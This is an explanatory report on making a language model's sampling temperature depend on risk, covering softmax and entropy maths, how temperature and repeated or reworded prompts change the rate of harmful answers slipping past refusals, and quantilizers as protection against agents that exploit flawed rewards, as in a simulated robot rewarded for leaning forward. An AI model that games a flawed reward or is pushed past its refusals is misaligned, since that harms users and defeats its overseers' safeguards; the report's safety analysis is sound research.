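# Setting a Language Model's Output Randomness by Risk

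## What does it mean to set a model's randomness by risk?

Setting a language model's randomness by risk means adjusting it to the situation, so that output is close to deterministic where a bad answer could do serious harm and more random where mistakes do little harm and variety is useful. A model writes its answers one token at a time, each token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. The decoder can always take the most probable token, so that the same prompt should yield the same answer each time, or it can draw at random, so that answers vary. Developers control this with a few numerical settings, of which temperature is the best known, and they usually fix those settings once for a whole application rather than adjusting them by risk.

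Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries outputs and receives rewards for them. There, a model is called a policy, a rule that gives each context a probability distribution over outputs. Randomness is a property of that distribution, usually measured by entropy.

### From scores to tokens

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, set out the computation. For a context $x$, the network produces a raw score $z_i(x)$, or logit, for each token $i$ in a vocabulary of $K$ tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

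$$p_T(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them add up to one. $T$ is the temperature, a name that comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) notes. At $T=1$ the model's own distribution stands unchanged. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and makes the role of $T$ plain:

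$$\frac{p_T(i \mid x)}{p_T(j \mid x)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

A token's probability depends only on the gaps between scores, and temperature stretches or shrinks those gaps without changing the ranking of the tokens. Halving $T$ squares the odds between two tokens, and doubling it takes the square root.

As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks $\arg\max_i p(i \mid x)$ at every step. The formula divides by $T$, so software handles $T=0$ separately by picking the top token directly. Even then, a deployed system may give different answers to the same prompt because the serving hardware can shift the scores slightly.

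Suppose a model has received a harmful request and can continue with either "refuse" or "comply", and "refuse" scores 3 points higher. At temperature $T$, the probability of "comply" is then $1/(1+e^{3/T})$.

| Temperature | "refuse" | "comply" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.017 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.191 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0.475 |

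The network's scores are the same in every row, but a model that is 20 times as likely to refuse as to comply at $T=1$ complies almost one time in five at $T=2$. Real refusals run over many tokens, but the simplification is less crude than it looks, because Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) observe in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that a few greedily chosen tokens are usually enough to tell whether a model is refusing.

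Decoders also use truncation, which deletes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. Min-p keeps a token only if its probability reaches a set fraction $\beta$ of the top token's:

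$$p_T(i \mid x) \ge \beta \cdot \max_j p_T(j \mid x)$$

The min-p cut-off therefore rises when one token is much more likely than the rest and falls when no token stands out. If truncation is applied after temperature, top-p with $p=0.95$ deletes "comply" from the example at any temperature below about 1.02, and min-p with $\beta=0.1$ deletes it below about 1.30. Just above those temperatures, the probability of "comply" jumps from zero to about 5% and 9% respectively. A decoder can thus be fully deterministic at a temperature that seems permissive, so a temperature means little without the truncation setting.

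### Measuring the spread

The entropy of a single step, or token entropy, is

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(i \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(i \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. It is zero when one token is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, as in the table above.

For a whole response $Y$, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, use the expected negative log-probability of everything the model writes. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, this equals the expected sum of the token entropies:

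$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(Y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead divide by the length of the response and call the average policy entropy. The choice matters when responses are long. The mathematics model in their experiments began reinforcement learning at an average of about 0.25 nats per token, which looks small but adds up to 50 nats over 200 tokens, the same entropy as a choice among about $5 \times 10^{21}$ equally likely responses.

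Errors add up in a similar way. If each token has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of falling outside the set of valid continuations, a response of $L$ tokens stays valid with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^L$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and under 2% after 4,000. *TRE* (2026), a study of exploration in reinforcement learning, reports a similar pattern in practice. On a mathematics task, a mild reward for entropy improved results when outputs were short, but rewards of every strength tested made results worse once the token budget reached 4,096.

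Temperature applies to individual tokens, and sharpening each token's distribution does not sharpen the distribution over whole responses in the same proportion. Suppose opening A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while opening B has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a response with probability 0.06, although the response through B has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding therefore makes an output repeatable, but not necessarily the model's most probable response. Cao and colleagues discuss an alternative that applies a temperature $\tau$ to the whole response, raising the probability of each complete response to the power $1/\tau$ and renormalising. It cannot be computed in practice because the normalising sum runs over every possible response.

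### The general scheme

Write $r(x)$ for the estimated risk of context $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever produces the estimate is the risk assessor: a classifier, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the model itself or a fixed rule. The scheme sets

$$T(x) = f(r(x)), \qquad f \text{ decreasing}$$

A simple choice is to lower the temperature linearly from $T_{\max}$ at zero risk to $T_{\min}$ at full risk. A cruder choice is a gate, which uses greedy decoding whenever $r(x)$ passes a threshold and ordinary sampling otherwise.

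The designer can also choose the entropy and compute the temperature from it, by picking a decreasing function $h$ and solving $H(p_T(\cdot \mid x)) = h(r(x))$ for $T$. If the chosen entropy is within the range that temperature can reach, the solution is unique, because entropy increases with temperature. The derivative of entropy with respect to $T$ is the variance of the scores under $p_T$ divided by $T^3$, which is positive unless all the scores are equal.

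The two versions behave differently when the model is undecided. In the example with a gap of 3, an entropy target of 0.05 nats gives a temperature of 0.63 and leaves "comply" with a probability just under 1%. If the gap shrinks to 1, a fixed temperature of 0.63 gives "comply" a 17% probability, while the entropy target lowers the temperature to 0.21 and keeps the probability just under 1%. The entropy version looks like the better specification for risky contexts, since the designer cares about the resulting probabilities and only indirectly about the temperature.

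No paper or post appears to state this scheme explicitly, and its parts come from separate literatures. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) come closest in print. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, they argue that a model should "answer more freely" in low-risk settings and decline more readily where an incorrect action would have serious consequences. In their work, though, risk governs whether the model answers at all, and entropy plays no part. In an undated Hacker News discussion of the post *Alignment is not free*, a commenter, Alex_001, asks in passing, without proposing a mechanism, whether there could be "dual-mode models", with one mode for safety-critical tasks and a rawer one for creative work, "gated by context or user trust levels".

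Practical advice on temperature also comes close to setting it by risk, but it sorts tasks by subject. The French laboratory Mistral AI suggests that developers consider deterministic output for mathematics, classification, healthcare and reasoning. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico says temperature is usually described as a dial between precision and creativity, which it calls a useful starting point that assumes too much. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2024) says that guides at the time rarely cited evidence and that people chose temperatures largely by guesswork. Sorting by subject is also coarse, because a healthcare assistant would use the same temperature for a greeting as for advice on a dose.

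*FAB-Bench* (2026), a framework that generates test questions about semiconductor manufacturing, has an unusually explicit schedule of this kind. The temperature ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 for questions that demand high precision, from 0.5 to 0.9 for medium and from 0.6 to 1.0 for low. The schedule then subtracts 0.10 for questions about parameters and adds 0.05 for questions about applications. It also adds up to 0.25 after failed attempts to increase variety, which can conflict with the need for precision because the high- and low-precision ranges differ by only 0.2. The formula has the same form as the general scheme but uses required precision in place of risk.

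### Where the control acts

When the assessor works at the level of the whole prompt, it makes one decision before the answer begins. Howard and colleagues' method works this way. It returns the greedy response if that response is a refusal and otherwise samples at high temperature.

A finer method changes the temperature from token to token within one answer. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses a classifier to switch between greedy decoding and high-temperature sampling. *Thyme* (2025), a model that reasons about images partly by writing code, follows a fixed rule during training that sets the temperature to 0 in code blocks and 1 for ordinary reasoning. Without this rule, most of the code it wrote in training was invalid. Its designers decided in advance that code is the part most easily broken by randomness, so the system itself does not assess risk.

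Training offers a third place to intervene, and here the intervention changes the scores themselves, leaving the decoder alone. The standard device adds an entropy bonus to the reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward}\right] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

A larger $\alpha$ yields a more varied policy. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a variant that sets a minimum entropy and adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to meet it, with a separate weight for safety costs. In both forms, a single number applies to the whole policy. The general scheme would require a designer to make $\alpha$ or the entropy target depend on $r(x)$.

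Recent research on entropy in language models has focused on a different problem, which is that many reinforcement-learning algorithms reduce entropy even when developers don't intend it. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that developers should monitor and control entropy throughout training. In Xu and colleagues' runs, entropy fell sharply within the first 50 steps and then settled near zero. This collapse makes the policy less random for reasons unrelated to danger, and the work on preventing it aims to improve exploration, in which the model tries outputs other than the one it currently prefers.

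### Three meanings of risk

In this report, risk is the probability of a harmful outcome weighted by its severity. Summed over possible outcomes $o$ with severity $s(o)$, that is

$$r(x) = \sum_o P(o \mid x)\, s(o)$$

The definition is circular. Risk depends on the outcome of what the model writes, the text depends on the temperature, and the scheme sets the temperature by the risk. Designers can avoid this by judging the prompt alone, or by judging what the model would do at one reference setting, such as greedy decoding. Either way, the assessor estimates something simpler than the quantity in the formula.

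Research communities simplify risk in different ways. Researchers who study refusals treat a context as risky when the user asks for something harmful. Those who study agents, such as Wu and colleagues, consider the consequences of a wrong action, even when the request is innocent. *Control the Temperature* uses "sampling risk" for the danger that a random draw at some position leads to a wrong final answer, which is error risk and doesn't account for severity.

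A request can easily be high in one of these quantities and low in another. A request for instructions to build a bomb is harmful even though the model may know the answer. A well-meaning employee may ask the model to tidy up a customer database, where a mistake could destroy years of records. A hard homework problem has a high risk of error, but an error would do almost no harm. An assessor for one of these risks would misjudge the others, so a result about one kind of risk can't be applied to another without further evidence.

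The word "temperature" can also mislead. *UpSafe°C* (2025) offers a "safety temperature" that runs in the opposite direction. At 0.1 the model shows minimal safety awareness, and at 1.0 it puts risk mitigation first. This setting controls caution and is unrelated to the $T$ in the softmax formula.

### Output entropy and risky outcomes

Entropy measures how much a model's outputs vary, while risk depends on the consequences of those outputs. An agent that always runs the same untested database migration has zero entropy, but if the migration has a 1% chance of destroying records worth $1 million, each run has an expected loss of $10,000. An assistant that picks evenly among fifty polite wordings of the same correct reply has an entropy of 3.9 nats and creates no risk.

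The law of total variance separates the two effects. Let $C$ be the loss that follows from an output $Y$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_Y\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid x, Y]\big) + \mathbb{E}_Y\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid x, Y)\big]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}_Y(\mathbb{E}[C \mid x, Y])$ measures how much the expected loss varies across the model's possible outputs, and greedy decoding removes it. The other term is the uncertainty that remains in the world once the output is fixed. No decoder setting removes that uncertainty, and greedy decoding can increase it if the output it selects has a highly uncertain loss.

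In a chat, a different draw may change only the phrasing, but for an agent, a difference of a few tokens can change the action it takes. Hydari and Iqbal give an invented customer-support agent four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate, ask for clarification or deny the request. Raising the temperature from $T=0.5$ to $T=2$ increases the probability of a denial from 0.1% to 7.9%. The relevant quantity is therefore the entropy over actions, which can never exceed the entropy over text and is often far smaller. A rule that reduces token entropy to control actions also removes harmless variation.

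Low entropy can also accompany bad outcomes. *RiskPO* (2025) describes how models fail on hard problems by placing much of their probability on incorrect outputs, which makes them confidently and consistently wrong. Sharpening such a distribution makes the same errors more frequent. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) pointed out that maximising expected reward, which improves the average outcome, does not necessarily prevent rare, very large losses.

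By contrast, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that rewarding entropy can make a simulated agent safer. The agent avoids positions that leave it few safe actions, such as a cliff edge, because future entropy roughly measures how many options it will still have. However, the result comes from control problems in which the environment or the penalties already rule out failure, and nothing comparable limits which tokens a language model can choose. A related study, *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), rewards variety in the situations an agent visits and proves that this may worsen performance when the aim is to avoid risk.

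"Risk-sensitive" training is different again, since it changes how much unusually good or bad results count during training. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) varied a parameter that makes training more risk-seeking. Entropy was lowest when the parameter was zero, but it did not rise consistently as the parameter grew. A developer therefore cannot use a policy's entropy to judge how cautious it is.

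## When should less randomness reduce harm in theory?

Less randomness reduces harm when the model already prefers the safe output and increases it when the model prefers the harmful one. A model with only two possible outputs is enough to derive this. Let $d$ be the score of the safe output minus the score of the harmful one. The softmax formula then gives the probability of harm as

$$h(T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{d/T}}$$

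and its slope with respect to temperature is

$$\frac{dh}{dT} = \frac{d}{T^2}\, h(1-h)$$

Everything on the right except $d$ is positive, so the sign of $d$ determines whether lowering the temperature reduces or increases the probability of harm. With $d=3$, as in the earlier refusal example, lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to zero reduces the probability of harm from 4.7% to zero. With $d=-1$, the probability rises from 73% at $T=1$ to 88% at $T=0.5$ and 100% under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy when $d$ is negative, because with two outputs no temperature brings the probability of harm below one half.

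A risk assessor can give a prompt a high score for two different reasons. If the harm would be severe but the model is unlikely to cause it, lowering the temperature helps. If the model will probably produce the harmful output, lowering the temperature makes the harm more likely, so the system should instead refuse or send the prompt to another model or a human. A designer therefore needs separate estimates of how severe the harm would be and which output the model is most likely to produce.

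### A mixture of prompts

In practice the designer rarely knows the sign of $d$ for each prompt. Suppose an assessor flags a group of prompts as risky, and a share $w$ of them have $d=-1$ while the rest have $d=3$. Greedy decoding causes harm on all of the first kind and none of the second, so its harm rate is $w$. At $T=1$ the rate is $0.047(1-w) + 0.731w$. Greedy decoding does better when

$$w < \frac{0.047}{0.047 + 0.269} \approx 0.15$$

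Here greedy decoding reduces harm by 0.047 on a prompt of the safe kind. On a prompt of the other kind, it removes the 0.269 chance that random sampling would avoid harm.

| Share of prompts with $d=-1$ | Greedy | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| 15% | 15.0% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 25.3% |

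A temperature of 0.5 causes less harm than greedy decoding in every row but the first. As $T$ falls towards zero, harm on the safe prompts shrinks like $e^{-3/T}$, while the chance of escape on the others shrinks much more slowly, like $e^{-1/T}$. A little randomness therefore prevents more harm than it causes whenever the model's wrong preferences are weaker than its right ones. The benefit is small, though. At a 10% share, the best temperature is about 0.55 and reduces harm only from 10% to 9%. If the wrong preferences are stronger, greedy decoding causes less harm than a temperature slightly above zero.

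Differences in severity move the break-even point much further. If harm on the $d=-1$ prompts is ten times as bad as on the others, greedy decoding causes less harm than $T=1$ only when the $d=-1$ prompts make up less than about 1.7% of the group. Such a case is plausible, since a model may well handle familiar dangers correctly and fail on unfamiliar ones.

### From two outputs to long answers

Real models can refuse or comply in many ways, and temperature acts on each wording separately. Suppose a model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "I can't" 30%. Refusal is more probable overall, at 60%, but "Sure" is the most probable single opening. At $T=0.5$ its probability rises to 47%, and greedy decoding picks it every time. Whether lowering the temperature favours refusal therefore depends on the sign of the gap between individual tokens, which the refusal rate at $T=1$ does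 not reveal.

Long answers add a second complication, because sharpening each token is not the same as sharpening the whole response, as the earlier example of two openings showed. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Write $\alpha = 1/T$, and let $p(y)$ be the probability of a complete response $y$ at $T=1$. Temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every step, so the response ends up with probability

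$$r(y) = \frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the denominator were the same for all responses, the two-outcome formula would hold for whole answers, with $d$ as the difference in their log-probabilities. But $Z_t$ depends on the words already written. For $T<1$ it is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain of the next token and much smaller where many tokens are plausible. Dividing by a small number raises the result, so low-temperature sampling favours responses that pass through uncertain stretches, compared with what sharpening whole responses would do.

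*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example in which each answer is two tokens long and each token is either $a$ or $b$. The model starts with $a$ with probability 0.6. After $a$, one of the two tokens has probability 0.9, and after $b$, both are equally likely. Answers that start with $b$ have a total probability of 0.40 at $T=1$. Token sampling at $T=0.5$ reduces this to 0.308, while applying the same sharpening to whole answers reduces it to 0.213. If $b$ were the start of a harmful answer, token sampling would make harm about 44% more likely than the two-outcome formula suggests. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the difference arises because low-temperature sampling favours tokens with several unlikely completions, while sharpening whole answers favours tokens with a few likely ones.

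Lowering the temperature can also reduce harm at one point in an answer and increase it at another. The most likely token may be safe at the start and unsafe a hundred tokens later, and a single low temperature makes both more likely. The first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses, so the simple formula is a fair guide for refusals. It is a weaker guide for an agent's long sequence of actions, where any step could be harmful.

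### Repeated requests and shared failures

So far the calculation has covered one answer to one prompt. If each sample has an independent probability $p$ of harm, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% chance of failing on each sample, the chance of at least one failure is 40% over ten samples and 99.4% over a hundred. A truly deterministic model gives the same answer each time it gets a given prompt, so it either always fails on that prompt or never does.

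How much this matters depends on how often models have a small but real chance of failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding. With 10,000 samples per request at $T=1$, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These results compare one greedy answer with 10,000 draws, so they are little evidence about whether a single draw is dangerous. The comparison is fair for a user who repeatedly presses "regenerate", because 10,000 greedy answers from an exactly deterministic model would be identical.

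Users can also change the wording. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk of $n$ different queries, each with its own probability $p_i$ of producing the unwanted behaviour:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Deterministic decoding keeps an attacker from gaining anything by repeating the same prompt, but it doesn't protect against rewording. Every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, so the aggregate risk is 1 if any query fails. If 5% of wordings get through, an attacker who tries ten independent wordings again has a 40% chance of success. Angell and colleagues' results suggest that rewording can work in practice, since even innocent rewrites of a request could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

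Determinism also changes how failures are spread among users. Imagine 1,000 people send the same prompt. If the model samples with a 5% chance of harm, the number who receive a harmful answer will almost always be close to 50. Suppose instead that the model is deterministic and its developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its one answer is harmful. The expected number is still 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

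Whether determinism or sampling is preferable depends on how total harm grows with the number of failures. If one leak does all the damage, as with a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, determinism is better because it keeps the probability of a leak at 5%, while sampling makes a leak practically certain. Sampling is better if the damage grows faster than the number of failures. Fifty companies losing their records on the same day is a serious problem, but a thousand might overwhelm whoever has to restore them. If each failure adds the same amount of harm, the expected harm is the same either way.

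*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against deterministic inference partly because it makes an exploit reliably reproducible once someone has found it. The same property helps defenders, because one test of a prompt shows what every user who sends it will get. With sampling, a developer needs 59 samples to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs 5% of the time. The paper also argues that deterministic tests underestimate rare failures. This is a strong objection to testing a model with greedy decoding and then deploying it with sampling. If the deployed model also uses greedy decoding, the objection applies only to prompts that nobody tested.

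### What decision theory recommends

For a single agent that knows the right objective, randomness has no value. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$. A random policy $\pi$ achieves

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \le \max_a Q(a)$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Some deterministic choice is therefore always at least as good. The argument has nothing to do with stakes, and it would make the agent deterministic everywhere, including where mistakes are cheap. The case for randomness in low-risk contexts has to come from something the inequality leaves out, such as a wish for variety or the chance to learn from untried options. An opponent can also create a need for it. In matching pennies, where one player wins by guessing the other's choice, any predictable player loses, and an attacker who looks for prompts that break a model is an opponent of roughly this kind.

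In the model of McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, players are more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility but still make mistakes, and they expect others to do the same. The most common version uses the softmax formula with utilities in place of token scores. As the errors shrink to zero, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

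Softmax choice over utilities becomes less random by itself as stakes grow. With two actions whose utilities differ by $g$, the worse one has probability $1/(1+e^{g/T})$. At $T=1$ that is 27% when $g=1$ and 0.0045% when $g=10$. The expected loss from mistakes is

$$\frac{g}{1+e^{g/T}}$$

which rises to a maximum of about $0.28T$ and then falls towards zero. However large the stakes become, an agent of this kind never expects to lose more than $0.28T$ per decision through its own randomness, and it achieves this at a constant temperature. If language models chose in this way, nobody would need to set their temperature by risk.

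*Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) defines a proper equilibrium using players who sometimes make mistakes, but make worse mistakes less often. A player must choose the worse of any two actions at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as the better one, and the equilibrium is the limit of this behaviour as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second-best of three actions gets at most 1% of the best one's probability, and the worst gets at most 0.01% of it. Only the ranking matters, so a mistake that costs $10 million and one that costs $10 have the same cap on their probability if they have the same rank. Softmax choice at temperature $T$ meets Myerson's condition when each action's utility is at least $T\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ above the next one's, or $4.6T$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

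Neither theory is strong evidence that real agents behave this way. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that the general form of quantal response can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game of this type, so a good fit to experimental data shows little without further assumptions, such as the softmax form. According to the abstract of *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017), Myerson's concept does not justify its central premise, that players make severe mistakes less often than harmless ones. A language model likewise has no built-in mechanism that makes it err less often when more is at stake, so a developer would have to add one.

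### Why token scores are not utilities

The softmax formula has the same form in game theory and in a decoder, but its inputs are different. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so a token's score is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability that the token comes next. A continuation with a high score is common, but it may still be harmful.

Later training brings in something closer to utility without replacing the original scores. As *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes it, developers look for a policy that maximises expected reward while penalising distance from the base model, the one that pre-training produced. With the usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, the ideal solution is

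$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,\text{reward}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms turns the gap between a safe and a harmful answer into a sum:

$$d = d_{\text{base}} + \frac{\Delta\text{reward}}{\beta}$$

Here $d_{\text{base}}$ is the gap in the base model and $\Delta\text{reward}$ is the safe answer's reward minus the harmful one's. Suppose the harmful answer is 1,000 times as common in the base model, so that $d_{\text{base}} = -6.9$, and the safe answer earns 3 more points of reward. With $\beta = 1$, $d$ is $-3.9$, so the harmful answer is still more likely after training, even though the reward function correctly ranks the safe one higher. Greedy decoding would choose the harmful answer every time. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.4 makes $d$ positive because it increases the weight on the reward term only. Lowering the temperature increases both terms by the same factor,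 so the sign of $d$ doesn't change.

A risk-dependent temperature can therefore solve only part of the problem. If the designer sets $T$ in inverse proportion to severity, $d/T$ grows with the stakes, just as it does for an agent that chooses by utility. The model then gives its preferred answer more often as the stakes rise, but this reduces harm only if training has made the safe answer the preferred one.

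### The case for keeping some randomness

The decision-theoretic argument assumes that the objective is correct. Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016) assumes instead that people leave things out when they write an objective down. A powerful system that maximises the written objective may then find an action that scores very well because of an omission. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a trading agent whose instructions mention only profit and which causes a market crash. The harder the system searches, the more likely it is that the top-scoring action scores well because of an error in the objective.

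Softmax choice doesn't protect against a flawed objective. It becomes less random when the utilities appear far apart, so if the objective overrates a disastrous action by a large enough margin, the agent takes that action almost every time. McKelvey and Palfrey's formula relies on the agent's own measure of the stakes, which Taylor doubts.

She proposes limiting how far the agent may depart from a trusted source of actions. Let $D$ be a distribution over actions, such as those a human might take with their usual frequencies, and let $U$ be the imperfect objective. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by $U$, keeps the best ones until their total probability under $D$ reaches $q$, and samples from those in proportion to $D$. With $q=1$ it imitates $D$, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser of $U$ over the actions with nonzero probability under $D$.

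The safety guarantee has a short proof, which Carey (2019) sets out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Keeping a fraction $q$ of the probability and rescaling it to one multiplies the probability of each action by at most $1/q$. Let $Q_q$ be the resulting distribution and $c(a) \ge 0$ any cost, including one that nobody has thought of. Then

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

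A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. Suppose a human would take a disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, and the flawed objective ranks that action first. A maximiser takes it every time, but a 0.1-quantilizer takes it once in 1,000 decisions.

Taylor also showed that no other policy with the same guarantee scores higher on $U$. To keep the expected cost within $1/q$ times its value under $D$ for every possible cost function, a policy must keep each action's probability within $1/q$ times its probability under $D$, because that action could be the only costly one. The highest-scoring policy within this limit gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, which is quantilizing. The guarantee requires randomness when individual actions are rare under $D$, because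 a policy that always takes one action multiplies that action's probability by $1/D(a)$, which may be very large. The post *when to use quantilization* points out that most attempts to combine imitation with optimisation in a single score fail for the same reason, since the agent still tends to settle on one action.

Carey shows that the guarantee holds when actions may be far worse than the objective suggests but not much better. If hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, either plain maximising or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. The bound also offers little protection when $D$'s expected cost is large, because it allows up to ten times that cost.

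He tested agents in three simulated tasks and gave them a misleading reward in each. For example, he rewarded a robot for leaning forward when its real task was to hop forward. In all three tasks, the agents that maximised the reward exploited it and did badly at the real task, while the quantilizers did better. However, only the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ in the hopping task clearly outperformed plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in video pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee held.

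### Does the bound apply to greedy decoding?

If the model's own distribution at $T=1$ serves as $D$, greedy decoding has a formal bound on harm. It always produces one response $y^*$, so its expected cost is at most $1/D(y^*)$ times that of ordinary sampling. The earlier examples reach this bound exactly. When "Sure" has a probability of 40%, greedy decoding makes harm $1/0.4 = 2.5$ times as likely. For a one-word decision in which the model is 95% confident, the bound is only 1.05. For an answer of several hundred words, the most probable response might have a probability of $10^{-20}$, which gives a bound of $10^{20}$, far too loose to be useful.

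The danger Taylor described applies less directly to greedy decoding. She was concerned with selection by an outside objective, which can favour actions because they are bizarre. Greedy decoding picks the token to which the model itself assigns the highest probability at each step, so it tends towards ordinary continuations. Best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a developer generates $N$ answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, is much closer to the kind of selection she had in mind. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this method is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers.

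For a single token, top-p truncation is nearly a quantilizer whose objective is the token's own probability. The tokens it keeps have a total probability of at least $p$, so rescaling makes none of them more than $1/p$ times as likely. At $p=0.95$, the expected harm from one choice rises by at most about 5%. But these increases multiply over a long answer, so after 100 tokens the expected harm could be up to 169 times as high. MIRI lists repeated decisions among the situations in which quantilizers behave poorly.

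Reinforcement learning complicates the choice of $D$. If developers train a model hard on a flawed reward, its most probable answers may be the ones that exploit the flaw, and greedy decoding would then select them, as Taylor feared. Sampling from the same model at $T=1$ would help little if training had already made those answers nearly certain, because the trustworthy distribution was the one before training. Taylor's argument doesn't support high temperatures either. Raising the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=2$ in the refusal example makes the harmful answer 3.8 times as likely, and the factor would be larger for a rarer answer.

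## What happens to harmful outputs when temperature changes for every prompt?

Changing the temperature for every prompt has a small and inconsistent effect on how often language models give harmful answers. Higher temperatures more clearly make a model less consistent, so it is more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and comply with it on another. The experiments behind these findings apply one decoder setting to all prompts and include no risk assessor, so they test only the decoder's part of the general scheme. All the prompts invite harm, so the experiments provide no evidence about low-risk contexts.

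### Consistency of refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard test collections. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation. A seed is the number that fixes a sequence of random draws. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

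A request flips at a given temperature if its five answers do not all receive the same label. The table gives the percentage of requests that flipped.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 19.4 |

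More than half of the average increase occurs between $T=0$ and $T=0.3$. A designer who wants consistent refusals would therefore lose much of the benefit of greedy decoding by choosing a low temperature instead.

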